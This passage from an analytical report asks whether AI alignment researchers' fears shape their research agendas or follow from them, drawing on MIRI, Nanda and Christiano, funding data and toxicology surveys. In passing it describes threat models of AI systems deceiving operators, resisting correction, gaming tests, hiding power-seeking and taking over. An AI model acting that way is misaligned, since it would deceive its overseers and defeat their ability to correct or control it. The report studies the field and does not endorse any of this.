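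*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a much larger study, doesn't help answer this question because its 272 experts rated how severe risks were and who should deal with them, not which remedies would work. It recommends a separate study of remedies.

### What outsiders don't know

Outsiders have less reason to overrate a field, but they also know less about it. A theorist who rates interpretability 3.1 may have read only two papers on it. AE Studio's respondents could predict which directions their colleagues favoured, so an outsider with no real opinion could base a rating on the field's reputation. Such ratings would look independent but add little information.

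*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) studied reviewers of grant applications at the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. According to the American Economic Association's summary, Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant's work if the reviewer had cited it. Reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. The benefits of their expertise at least matched the harm from their bias, so replacing them with impartial outsiders could have made the funding decisions worse.

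Reviewers don't always favour familiar work. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020) cites a study of 1,044 reviewers of funding applications, in which those who considered themselves more expert tended to give harsher scores. Its own data, from a sample about a sixth of that size, showed at most a marginal trend in the same direction. However, people may judge single projects differently from whole fields. An interpretability researcher could think most interpretability papers are poor and still believe the field matters more than any other.

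Li could separate reviewers' knowledge from their bias by comparing their scores with how often the funded work was later cited. Alignment has no such record yet, since nobody can observe which research area prevented a catastrophe. A survey could therefore measure the gap between insiders' and outsiders' ratings fairly cheaply, but it couldn't show how much of that gap comes from insiders' knowledge and how much from wishful thinking.

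## Does belief choose the work, or does the work shape belief?

Probably both happen, but nobody seems to have collected the records that would show how much each contributes among alignment researchers. Researchers may choose an agenda because it addresses something they already fear, or come to fear whatever their agenda addresses. Fears and agendas can also match because employers and funders select people whose fears fit the work, because a mentor passes on both, or because authors name whichever danger best introduces a paper. All of these explanations could produce the same results in a single survey.

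### Christiano and Nanda on what comes first

In *AMA*, an April 2021 question-and-answer thread, Neel Nanda asked Paul Christiano why people had written so few concrete accounts of how AI leads to catastrophe, and whether neglected threat models would imply very different research. Christiano (2021) guessed that there were few because any concrete account is almost certainly wrong, writing one takes a long time, and it isn't clear what to do with the finished story, since "most people have some specific theory of change they are more excited about".

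This surprised Nanda, who had supposed that a theory of change usually rests on a threat model, so people with different threat models end up with different research interests. He thought someone who fears a world run by AI systems that nobody can understand was very different from someone who fears an AI maximising a slightly wrong goal. He asked whether his view was a bad model of how researchers think.

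Christiano replied, without saying yes or no, that most people have expectations about things like how explicitly AI systems will represent their preferences and how well humans will understand them. He said his doubts had mostly been about filling in the details of one particular story.

This exchange is limited evidence, because Christiano was guessing why few people write scenarios rather than describing how they choose jobs. But his answer suggests another possibility, that a general picture of future AI comes first and leads to both the fear and the method. Someone who expects AI systems to have definite goals that people can't infer from the systems' behaviour could, for that reason, both fear hidden goals and become interested in interpretability.

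The next year, in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Nanda described his own entry into the field, which partly reversed the order he had supposed. He started with the general idea that something smarter than people is scary, then did three internships, in mathematical safety theory, fairness and bias in machine learning, and interpretability. He took an interpretability job at Anthropic because the subject excited him, though he wasn't sure it was the best option. He developed clearer views about how interpretability might prevent a catastrophe later, by doing the research and talking to colleagues, including his mentor Chris Olah.

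In Nanda's case, a broad worry about AI led him into the field, and the job shaped his beliefs about how the work would help. His usual question to other researchers was why, concretely, their work reduces existential risk. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that safety people love asking such questions, but that predicting the future is pretty hard.

### Two histories with the same result

In a hypothetical group of 100 newcomers to alignment research, half think scenario A is the main danger and half think scenario B is. One research agenda has 50 places for work on A, and another has 50 places for work on B.

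If 80% of the newcomers join the agenda that matches their belief, each agenda has 40 matching believers and 10 mismatched ones, and nobody has changed their mind. If the newcomers instead join at random, each agenda starts with 25 of each. The split still becomes 40 to 10 if 15 of the 25 mismatched people in each agenda later adopt the matching belief.

| | Belief chose the work | Work shaped belief |
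|---|---|---|
| Matching believers in each agenda at entry | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| People in both agendas who later converted | 0 | 30 |
| Matching believers in each agenda when surveyed | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |

A survey taken at the end can only measure the numbers in the last row. Asking more people wouldn't help, since 1,000 newcomers would end up split 400 to 100 within each agenda under either explanation.

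Mixtures of the two histories also work. Let s be the share of people who join the matching agenda, and c the share of mismatched people who later convert. The share who match in the end is

m = s + (1 − s)c

An 80% match (m = 0.8) could come from s = 0.8 and c = 0, or from s = 0.5 and c = 0.6. One survey measures only m, so it can't determine s and c.

Recording people's beliefs when they join would supply s, but the formula would then give c only if nobody left. Suppose people join at random, nobody converts, and 19 of the 25 mismatched people in each agenda quit, lose their funding or ignore the survey. Then 25 of the 31 who answer match, or 81%. A researcher who knew only that the match had risen from 50% to 81% would wrongly calculate that about 60% of the mismatched people had converted. To avoid this mistake, the researcher would have to follow the same individuals, including the ones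 who left.

A lasting match between researchers' beliefs and their agendas is harder to explain by choice alone, because people change their minds. If an agenda has 40 researchers who believe in its threat scenario and 10 who doubt it, and one in ten of each group switches for reasons unrelated to work, the split becomes 37 to 13. More rounds would move the split towards even. If it stays at 40 to 10 for many years, then believers must keep joining, doubters must keep leaving, or doubters must keep becoming believers for some other reason.

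### How work could change a belief

Researchers learn things on the job, so an interpretability researcher may see signs of hidden goals that outsiders have missed and become more worried for good reason. If this knowledge explains why researchers' threat models match their agendas, outsiders who study the same evidence should change their views in the same way. Some insiders should also become less worried, because some of the evidence will be reassuring.

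Attention could have a similar effect without any new evidence. Someone who thinks about deceptive AI every day can easily imagine it, but may have spent only an hour thinking about war. If attention is the cause, working through the other scenarios in detail should reduce the difference.

Self-interest is harder to detect. It is unpleasant to conclude that your work doesn't matter, and bad for your career to say so publicly. A researcher influenced by these pressures might sincerely believe the convenient answer, and so might still give the same answer when promised confidentiality. A better sign of self-interest would be an estimate of the work's importance that barely changed after bad news about the agenda but fell once the researcher had another job.

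Nanda describes a way to adopt beliefs deliberately. In his example, a newcomer has no reason to favour any of ten good safety researchers who all believe different things. The newcomer should give each a 10% chance of being right, but will get much more research done by picking one at random, fully adopting that person's views and working on that person's agenda. Nanda accordingly separates what he believes from his own reasoning from what he believes all things considered, including other people's views.

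If ten newcomers followed the strategy, a survey would find a perfect match between their beliefs and their agendas or none at all, depending on its wording. Each would strongly endorse their own agenda when asked for their own view, but give it a 10% chance when asked for an overall judgment.

Mentors may be a common cause, since a student may get both a research topic and a threat model from the same person. Nanda thinks the point of a research mentor is to lend the student a conceptual framework, which the student slowly absorbs. According to the *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, 61% of scholars said that at least half of the programme's value came from their mentor. If mentors explain the match between agendas and threat models, students of one mentor should have similar threat models even when they work on different topics, and the threat models of researchers on the same agenda should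 vary with who trained them.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes influences that reach more people, including web forums, career advice, forecasts and prize competitions. These could explain why people across the field share many beliefs. They do less to explain why an evaluator and a governance researcher would fear different things, unless forums or advisers steer people with different worries to different jobs.

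### Do safety workers profit from fear?

In one forecasting exercise, AI experts gave a much higher chance of human extinction than superforecasters did. In a 2023 discussion of the exercise, one commenter said the gap arose because AI safety workers have a giant financial and status incentive to exaggerate the danger.

Another reader, baffled by this, replied that AI safety wouldn't make the top thousand careers for someone who wanted to be rich and famous. There is some evidence that these people have other options. Nanda was choosing between AI safety and quantitative finance, which he knew he would enjoy and regarded as the safe, easy path. In the 2023 MATS group, 41% said they might otherwise have worked at a tech company. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, observe that the AI industry's extremely high wages make it far better able to attract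 talent than nonprofits and universities.

The critic answered that safety workers' jobs and standing still depend on the risk being high. This argument is better than the original, because having other options mostly explains why people didn't enter the field for money. It is less relevant to someone who has spent ten years building skills and a reputation around one danger. Many safety researchers also work inside the AI companies that pay those high wages. The sums have grown since 2023, and the field's largest grantmaker expects to allocate about $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026.

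A third participant objected that the explanation is too flexible. AI developers gain from playing the danger down, and people who study nuclear war or climate change could face the same accusation. The objection is fair because knowing who benefits from a belief doesn't show whether it is true. The accusation can still be tested by checking whether people's estimates change when their interests do.

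The critic had also suggested that people who overestimate the risk are more likely to become safety experts. One reply was that the same process leaves more sceptics among forecasters, because a forecaster who becomes worried about AI may leave forecasting to work on it. For example, if half of 100 forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the other half at 0.5%, their average is 5.25%. If 40 of the worried ones move into AI safety, the average among the remaining forecasters falls to about 2%, while the new safety researchers average 10%. The two averages now differ by a factor of about five and neither matches the original, although nobody has changed their mind.

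The incentive argument also applies better to disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is than to disagreement about what form it will take. All safety researchers have some stake in AI being dangerous, but an evaluator has no special stake in misuse being worse than hidden goals unless favoring one brings more money or prestige. It therefore matters how funders choose between agendas.

### What concentrated funding does

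A few donors provide most of the philanthropic money. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists $409 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, in 2025, about 72% of the total for funders with a figure for that year, though the bulletin may count some money twice. By the same calculation, Coefficient Giving's share should fall to about 54% in 2026, partly because the OpenAI Foundation expects to give $250 million, up from nothing in 2025. These figures exclude AI companies' spending on their own safety teams.

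Campos and Schiff argue that this funding let Open Philanthropy express "its strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels", including training, conferences, fellowships and new organisations. An outside tally of its public grants suggests how this can affect research agendas. In the tally, technical safety research received $28 million in 2024, with 68% going to evaluations and benchmarks, and funding for everything else had fallen by about 80% since 2022. The person who made the tally classified most grants by name alone, and someone at Open Philanthropy pointed out that some 2024 grants were missing. That person also confirmed that many of the past year's grants came from a call for proposals on evaluations.

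The funder asked for evaluations and got them, but that doesn't show that anyone's beliefs changed. The grants may have gone to people who already wanted to do evaluations. Harvard economist Kyle Myers studied this question at the US National Institutes of Health, which sometimes invites applications on particular topics. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), scientists were far more likely to apply if the topic resembled their earlier work, and the amount of money offered mattered much less. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers concluded that getting a scientist to change direction even slightly takes substantial funding.

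If alignment researchers behave the same way, a big grant programme for one agenda mostly selects people whose work is already close to it. But many alignment researchers are newcomers with little earlier work to abandon. Nanda, for example, tried three kinds of research in about a year. Funders may therefore have more influence over what newcomers start working on than over what established researchers switch to.

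Funding can also keep people on work they wouldn't choose. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports a survey of scientists funded by Fast Grants, which was set up to fund Covid-19 research quickly. In the survey, 78% said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints. This is compatible with Myers's result, since drawing scientists to a new topic can be expensive even if their current grants keep them on one they wouldn't have chosen.

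In alignment, constraints like these would weaken the match between researchers' private fears and their daily work. One critic of Open Philanthropy complained that promising people who would rather do theory were taking other work, which they expected not to matter, because those were the jobs available. The critic had recently met two people who had more or less burned out as a result. This anecdote comes from someone who wants more money for theory, but it shows how funding could make researchers' publications a poor guide to their beliefs.

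A researcher's papers might name a threat that matches their agenda even if they mainly fear something else. In its 2025 *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy told researchers to prepare for AI systems that might "pursue goals that no one gave them and harm people in the process". An applicant who mainly feared war would still have good reason to open a proposal with misaligned AI. If authors choose which dangers to name to suit their readers, the same person should name different dangers to different audiences, as Hobbhahn did.

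### Records that could separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about people whom researchers follow over time.

| Explanation | Beliefs before entry | Later changes | Private and published answers | If funding forces a change of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People choose work that fits their beliefs | Already match | Changes of belief come before changes of job | Similar | Belief stays the same |
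| Work changes beliefs | Match weakly or not at all | Beliefs move towards the agenda | Similar, if people are sincere | Belief moves towards the new work |
| Employers, funders or surveys select people | Match better among those chosen than among applicants | Mismatched people leave or stop answering | Similar | Belief stays the same |
| Authors tailor their introductions | Need not match | The stated danger changes with the audience | Private answers match less well | Stated danger changes at once |
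| Mentors or training shape both | Match appears during training | People with the same mentor change together | Similar | Belief stays closer to the mentor's |

Economists have run a similar test on their own students, who tend to be more self-interested and conservative than other students. Girardi and three colleagues surveyed 207 students at the start and end of a semester (Girardi 2024, *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*). Some were taking intermediate microeconomics and the others a nutrition course. The survey included games played for real money and questions about policy.

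On the first day, the economics students already liked markets much more than the nutrition students did. During the semester, the two groups' opinions changed by similar amounts, apart from a possible effect on views about immigration. Girardi concluded that the differences came from selection. But one semester is short, and a job in alignment research can last for years and involve a person's friends and income.

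Selection and conversion can also affect different beliefs in the same people. In a classroom survey of more than 500 students, Espín and co-authors found that economics students reported being more self-interested than other students from the first year. But only senior economics students were more likely than students in other subjects to think that higher unemployment benefits would make people unwilling to work. The researchers took this as evidence that economics attracts people with certain preferences and then teaches them certain beliefs, though students who disagreed might have switched subject before the final year. In another survey of first-year and final-year students, the gap between economics and psychology students' belief in the benefits of trade grew partly because psychology students became more sceptical. In alignment, the gap in worry between researchers who work on a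 threat and those who don't could likewise widen because the outsiders became less worried.

A repeated survey therefore needs a comparison group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares two forecasts that its LEAP panel made nine months apart. Panelists estimated how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. To show that interpretability work changes researchers' beliefs, a survey would have to find that new interpretability researchers move towards threat models about hidden goals more often than newcomers to other agendas do, because a similar share might change their minds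 in nine months whatever they worked on.

Sudden changes in funding could provide a stronger test. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund committed large sums to AI safety and related causes, then dissolved when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. The bankruptcy had nothing to do with the merits of any alignment agenda, so it could have pushed people into new work for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. If work shapes belief, grantees who had to change agendas should have come to fear the threats their new agenda addressed. They should have kept their old fears if researchers choose work to fit their beliefs, and some would have tried to return to their old agenda. But this test would require knowing what the grantees believed before the collapse.

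Training programmes could easily collect such records, since they already question people before they enter the field. One introductory AI safety course asked its applicants about their experience and career plans. Of the 342 people it accepted, about 18 were working in AI safety when they joined and about 123 were when the organisers checked later. Organisers of a course like this could also ask applicants which catastrophe they think is most likely, then repeat the question in a follow-up. With about 105 new entrants, the standard error on the share who matched at entry would be at most 5 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell an 80% match from a 50% one.

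## What happened to researchers' threat models when they changed their work?

In three well-documented cases, researchers changed their work but still feared that misaligned AI would take control. MIRI and Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind each lost confidence in a method. Paul Christiano, who has worked at an AI company, a nonprofit and a government institute, came to expect a faster catastrophe than before.

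| | Danger before | Danger after | Main reason given for the change | What changed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2014 to 2024 | A superintelligent AI takes resources from people and resists correction | People lose control of smarter-than-human AI and go extinct | Alignment research was too slow, and governments had become more receptive | Hope for the research |
| Nanda's team, 2025 | An AI hides its goals | The same | Simple methods worked better than ambitious ones | Confidence in the method, judging by publication dates |
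| Christiano, 2019 to 2026 | AI systems spread through society before people lose control | AI improves very quickly, perhaps inside one company, and people lose control | AI may soon automate AI research | Expected speed of progress |

### MIRI's move from mathematics to policy

In 2014 MIRI feared that a superintelligent AI would want resources that people were using. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argued that such an AI would have reasons to deceive its operators and resist changes to its design.

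Soares and Fallenstein didn't think even extensive testing could make a superintelligent AI safe. Their example was a program that other researchers had used to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned part of the circuit board into a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. A superintelligent AI could find much stranger solutions, so before anyone relied on a system, Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of why it would behave well.

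Ten years later MIRI feared much the same outcome. In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that losing control of smarter-than-human AI would lead to human extinction, but that MIRI would now probably put policy and communications ahead of research. Duleba (2024) described the aim as persuading major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide, in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*.

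MIRI lost hope in its research well before it took up policy. In 2017 it began a new research project, partly to find foundations for AI that would be easier to align than today's neural networks. Nate Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that this project had "largely failed", in that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans and turned to policy in 2023.

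Bourgon said MIRI changed its work because it had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public had responded to warnings about extinction better than MIRI expected. At a US Senate forum that year, the majority leader opened by asking attendees how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

Given the order of events, MIRI's fear of AI is unlikely to have come from campaigning against it. But the failure of MIRI's own research may have influenced its conclusion that the whole field was moving too slowly. A group whose research had gone well might have been more hopeful about the rest of the field.

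One person at MIRI shared the organisation's broad worry but disagreed with its new priorities in a note to the 2024 update. This person thought research was still what MIRI did best, and wanted more technical work that could support regulation, such as developing safety standards.

MIRI's timelines changed too. Soares and Fallenstein had explained why their work was worth starting even if smarter-than-human AI was decades away. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in the fall of 2023, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. After seeing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, some of them thought it more plausible that world-destroying AI would need few or no new algorithms. In Shah's terms, MIRI's development model changed while its risk model stayed much the same.

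Part of MIRI's history fits the idea that the dangers researchers describe follow their work. Soares and Fallenstein concentrated on misaligned AI, while Barnett and Scher's governance agenda also covers misuse, war and authoritarian governments. MIRI's new work may have drawn its attention to these dangers. But Barnett and Scher are different researchers from Soares and Fallenstein and wrote for a different audience, so it's possible that nobody at MIRI changed their mind.

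Money doesn't obviously explain the change of strategy. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) said it had about two years of reserves and didn't know whether the funders of its alignment research would pay for policy work. It thought fundraising might get easier or harder.

### Nanda's lower hopes for interpretability

Nanda published a list of 20 ways interpretability might reduce the danger from AI. In 2023, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* disputed most of them and argued that other methods would probably work better, particularly against deceptive AI.

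By May 2025 Nanda partly agreed. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, he extended his doubts to every current method of monitoring superintelligent systems and recommended several layers of defence. For example, researchers might set traps that tempt a model to reveal its intentions, with interpretability as a further check.

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that neither interpretability nor anything else could guarantee that an AI wasn't being deceptive, but he didn't want people to give up on the field. His interviewer, Wiblin, summarised the most ambitious version of Nanda's original vision as "probably dead".

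That December, Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team had hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, but now preferred methods it could test on today's models against a concrete safety goal. One of his examples was an Anthropic study of a Claude model's awareness of being tested, in which directly adjusting the model's internal activity had worked better than more complicated methods.

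The danger seemed more real to Nanda than before. He told 80,000 Hours that researchers were starting to see examples of problems they had previously only predicted. He still worried about deceptive AI after he came to doubt that interpretability could reliably find it. If he had been fitting his threat model to his method, he might have decided that deception mattered less.

This is good evidence that a researcher can criticise their own agenda without giving up the threat model behind it. It is weaker evidence about what happens when people change fields, because Nanda stayed in interpretability. He also still has a good reason to continue, since he thinks no other method can offer a guarantee. If he had moved to studying war or coups, his fears might have changed more.

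It is also hard to tell whether his beliefs or his team's work changed first. He published his doubts seven months before the talk, but the team may have begun changing direction even earlier. The same disappointing experiments could have caused both changes.

### Christiano's faster catastrophe

Christiano wrote *What failure looks like* in 2019, while he worked at OpenAI. In both of its stories, people use AI widely before they lose control. But if progress was very fast, he expected something closer to the sudden takeover he had called a stereotype, with the same basic problems arising inside an AI lab instead of across the world.

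He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research and whose evaluations team became METR. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he still described people losing control of AI through widespread use. They might delegate their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees and eventually be unable to take it back because the AI systems wouldn't let them.

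In 2023 Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. About half of the danger he saw therefore came from something other than takeover. He said that only one of his estimates, a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over, really related to his day job, and that he wouldn't recommend deferring to any of them. Someone who mainly wanted to promote his own field would probably not have said this.

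Christiano then led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and in September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he gave two main reasons for thinking the danger was now acute.

- AI may soon do all the work of AI researchers, and better AI would then speed up further research. Six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind current language models.
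- Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which might motivate the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. Recent incidents suggested to him that this was no longer only a theoretical possibility.

He said he was joining OpenAI because it could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion, so by his own account he chose the work because he feared that risk.

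Two months later he gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he began by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would be in charge, and that even a US president would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person is to stop the US military.

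Some details of Christiano's threat model had hardly changed since 2019. Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano said an AI could recruit human allies and leave the public unsure whether AI, a company or a government was to blame. In 2019 he had written that many people might sympathise with the AI systems, which would make the disaster hard to tell apart from an ordinary conflict. He also still worried that AI systems would game tests, and said in Toronto that they could already notice when people were testing them.

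The main difference is speed, and Christiano had already said in 2019 what he would expect if progress were fast. Most respondents to the 2020 scenario survey had moved away from the superintelligence scenario, but he has since moved towards it.

The change may look larger than it was because some people misread the 2019 essay. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained that the essay's wording had led journalists to conclude that a sudden or violent takeover was fairly unlikely. But Christiano had said plainly that a sudden takeover was probably not how AI would fail, so he did change his mind somewhat.

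Paul Christiano now recommends slowing down first. In Toronto he said that developers should stop training bigger and smarter models until they have the means to slow down later. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), he added that thieves could take the most advanced models or the methods behind them, so a company that paused for safety might lose its lead to a rival country. He has spent much of his career on technical research, but slowing down is a governance proposal. It follows from the same fear as before, though he now expects the danger sooner.

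### Did joining OpenAI change Christiano's estimate?

Christiano gave a higher estimate of the risk from AI after he joined OpenAI's board, so the new job might seem to have changed his fears. In September he put the risk of losing control over the next year at 4%. On 16 November he told Patel that the risk of takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

These answers may be closer than they look. Proportionally, 4% was already nearer to 10% than to 1%, since 4% is four times 1% and 10% is two and a half times 4%. Christiano also warned in 2023 that his estimates varied, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another.

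The longer forecasts are even harder to compare. In September he gave a 15% risk over three years, but in Toronto he called it "something like a coin flip". The September figure was his overall estimate, including the chance that people slow down, while the Toronto figure assumes that AI development continues as fast as possible.

His fear may have changed mostly in its timing. He told Patel that without a slowdown there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, and a risk of takeover significantly above 10%. If a takeover requires superintelligence, the chance that superintelligence leads to one within that year is more than

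0.10 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 30%

In 2023 he had put the chance of takeover at about 50% if nobody tried to avoid it. The two answers are compatible, so he may still think superintelligence is about as dangerous but expect it much sooner.

Public events also offer a simpler explanation than his new job. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, which people outside OpenAI could also see. And if the board seat had influenced him in the company's favour, he would hardly have said that AI companies should stop improving their algorithms "right now", though he said he was speaking as a private citizen.

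### Builders who became worried

MIRI's early history shows a clearer reversal. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent being would be more moral. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Yudkowsky then looked into the alignment problem for the first time and decided this assumption was completely wrong. MIRI changed its focus to alignment around 2003.

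In this case the danger Yudkowsky described did change, apparently because of his work. His conclusion went against the project he had just founded, so it is hard to explain as a convenient belief. It looks more like he learned from the problem he was working on.

Hinton gave a similar account of his own career in Toronto. He told Shivaune Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, that he and his peers had always assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. He now thinks that superintelligence is closer than he had believed and that nobody knows how to control it. His decades of building neural networks may have delayed his fear of them, but they didn't prevent it.

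### Why these histories are weak evidence

Three cases are very few. Even if three researchers picked at random from all those who changed their work had all kept their main fear, the share who do so could still be as low as 37%. At that share, three out of three would happen by chance about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

These three aren't a random sample either, because they are well known for leading organisations or writing influential essays. Someone who has publicly warned about AI takeover for years may find it embarrassing to drop the subject, while a junior researcher could change their mind without anyone noticing. Changes of mind at an organisation can also go unseen if the doubters leave.

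MIRI, Nanda and Christiano didn't change their work very much. All three still work on misaligned AI, so they had little reason to worry about a different threat. Someone who left interpretability to work on coups or nuclear war would provide a better test of whether researchers' work shapes their beliefs or they choose work that fits beliefs they already hold.

The documents are better evidence of what people said than of why they changed. The 2014 agenda, the 2019 essay and the 2020 admission of failure were all written before the later changes, so they weren't shaped by hindsight about them. But most of the explanations were given afterwards, sometimes by people with a reason to make the change look sensible. MIRI's 2024 end-of-year update, for example, also asked readers for donations. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee called the failed research push "absolutely the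 right bet" even though it had produced essentially nothing.

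## What have other sciences found about experts judging risks in their own field?

In other sciences, experts' views of a risk often differ by discipline or employer. The gaps range from large to barely detectable. The surveys can't show whether people chose jobs that suited their views or changed their views after taking them, but they cover far more people than the histories of MIRI, Nanda and Christiano.

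### Toxicologists and their employers

Toxicologists study how chemicals harm living things. Much of their evidence comes from animals, so they have to judge whether a chemical that gives rats cancer will also give it to people. A company that makes the chemical would usually prefer them to conclude that it won't.

Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology for a 1992 study. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, reports that the study found an "affiliation bias": toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. In 1994 some of the same researchers sent a similar survey to all 857 members of the British Toxicology Society, and 312 replied. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) gives the share of people in each kind of job who agreed with two statements about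 animal tests.

| Statement | Country | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will in humans | US | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| The same | Britain | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |
| An animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's | Britain | 51.7% | 36.9% | 50.0% |

On the cancer statement, the gap between academic and industry respondents is 27 percentage points in the US and 10 in Britain. The British survey had about 116 industry toxicologists and 82 academics, so the British gap has a standard error of about 7 points and could be due to chance.

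In the two British rows, industry toxicologists generally trusted animal tests more than academics did, but their agreement fell by 22 points when the test had found cancer, while the academics' agreement barely changed. Industry toxicologists in the US showed the same tendency. This pattern looks more suspicious than the gap itself, because people might answer this way if they accepted a method until it threatened their employer's product.

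The industry toxicologists' answers may also have an innocent explanation. Animal tests often use very high doses, and 86% of the British toxicologists thought that this makes cancer tests overstate the danger to people. Industry toxicologists had more experience of testing, so they may have known this weakness best. Agreement also fell by 15 points among government toxicologists, most of whom presumably had no product to protect.

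Employers' interests do not explain other results well. Academics were more likely than industry toxicologists, by over 15 percentage points, to call suntanning and alcohol a moderate or high risk, although few industry employers are likely to have had a stake in either. Gender may explain part of the difference. Women made up 38% of the academics but 23% of the industry group, and they rated nearly every hazard higher than men did. Slovic and colleagues concluded that further research was needed to sort out the causes. Neither survey recorded what people believed before they took their jobs, so neither can show whether their jobs shaped their views or their views affected which jobs they took.

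The British survey also found a small parallel to the interpretability researcher who trusts interpretability. Respondents all judged how strong the evidence for cancer was in the same results from four animal studies of an unnamed chemical. Those who often worked with animal tests tended to see stronger evidence, but the correlation was only 0.16, which accounts for about 3% of the variation (0.16² ≈ 0.03). Experience at reading such results might explain even this weak correlation.

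Toxicologists have a professional interest in chemicals being dangerous, because demand for their work depends on it. Critics make the same point about AI safety workers. Yet the American toxicologists were less worried about chemicals than the public was, and 74% of the British ones thought people worry more than necessary about getting cancer from chemicals. So having a stake in a danger doesn't reliably make experts exaggerate it. The public is an imperfect comparison group, though, because many people equate even a tiny exposure with almost certain harm. Chemists who don't study toxicity would be a better one.

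Researchers could in principle check who was right about animal tests by studying people exposed to each chemical, but the surveys didn't attempt this. Doing so might not settle the argument, because about 60% of the British toxicologists thought that studies of exposed people also tend to overestimate cancer risks.

### Nuclear waste and small doses of radiation

*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) compared 1,011 scientists and engineers by field and by employer. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, people at universities and in state or local government saw more risk than business consultants and people at private research laboratories or federal organisations.

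The study recorded both field and employer, so it can rule out the possibility that university respondents look more worried only because more of them are biologists. It can't show why worry differs between employers, because it surveyed people only once, after they had taken their jobs.

The life scientists also saw more environmental risk in general, which suggests that the fields differ in outlook, and not only because some life scientists study what radiation does to the body. *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists*, a related study of scientists in Colorado and New Mexico, found that women saw substantially more nuclear risk than men. The effects of gender and field added together, so a female biologist would tend to see the most risk.

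In *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues describe what appears to be the same group of 1,011, all members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in the same two states. About two-thirds of the people contacted replied, a good response rate. As in toxicology, the experts were less worried than the public, in this case about every stage from producing nuclear energy to storing the waste permanently. Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons, paid for the research, though a finding that scientists' views vary with their employer doesn't obviously serve Sandia's interests.

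The differences between fields and employers were statistically significant but may have been small. With 1,011 people split into two equal groups, a gap of about an eighth of a standard deviation would be significant.

A later study comes closer to comparing threat models because it asked scientists how the harm from radiation depends on the dose. Scientists have long disputed what small doses do. Under the "threshold" model, doses below a certain level do little or no harm. Under the "linear" model, harm is proportional to the dose all the way down. Under a third, "supralinear" model, small doses are disproportionately harmful. Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006), in *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards*, presented these models to 872 scientists at US national laboratories and 865 scientifically trained members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group active in nuclear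 debates since 1969.

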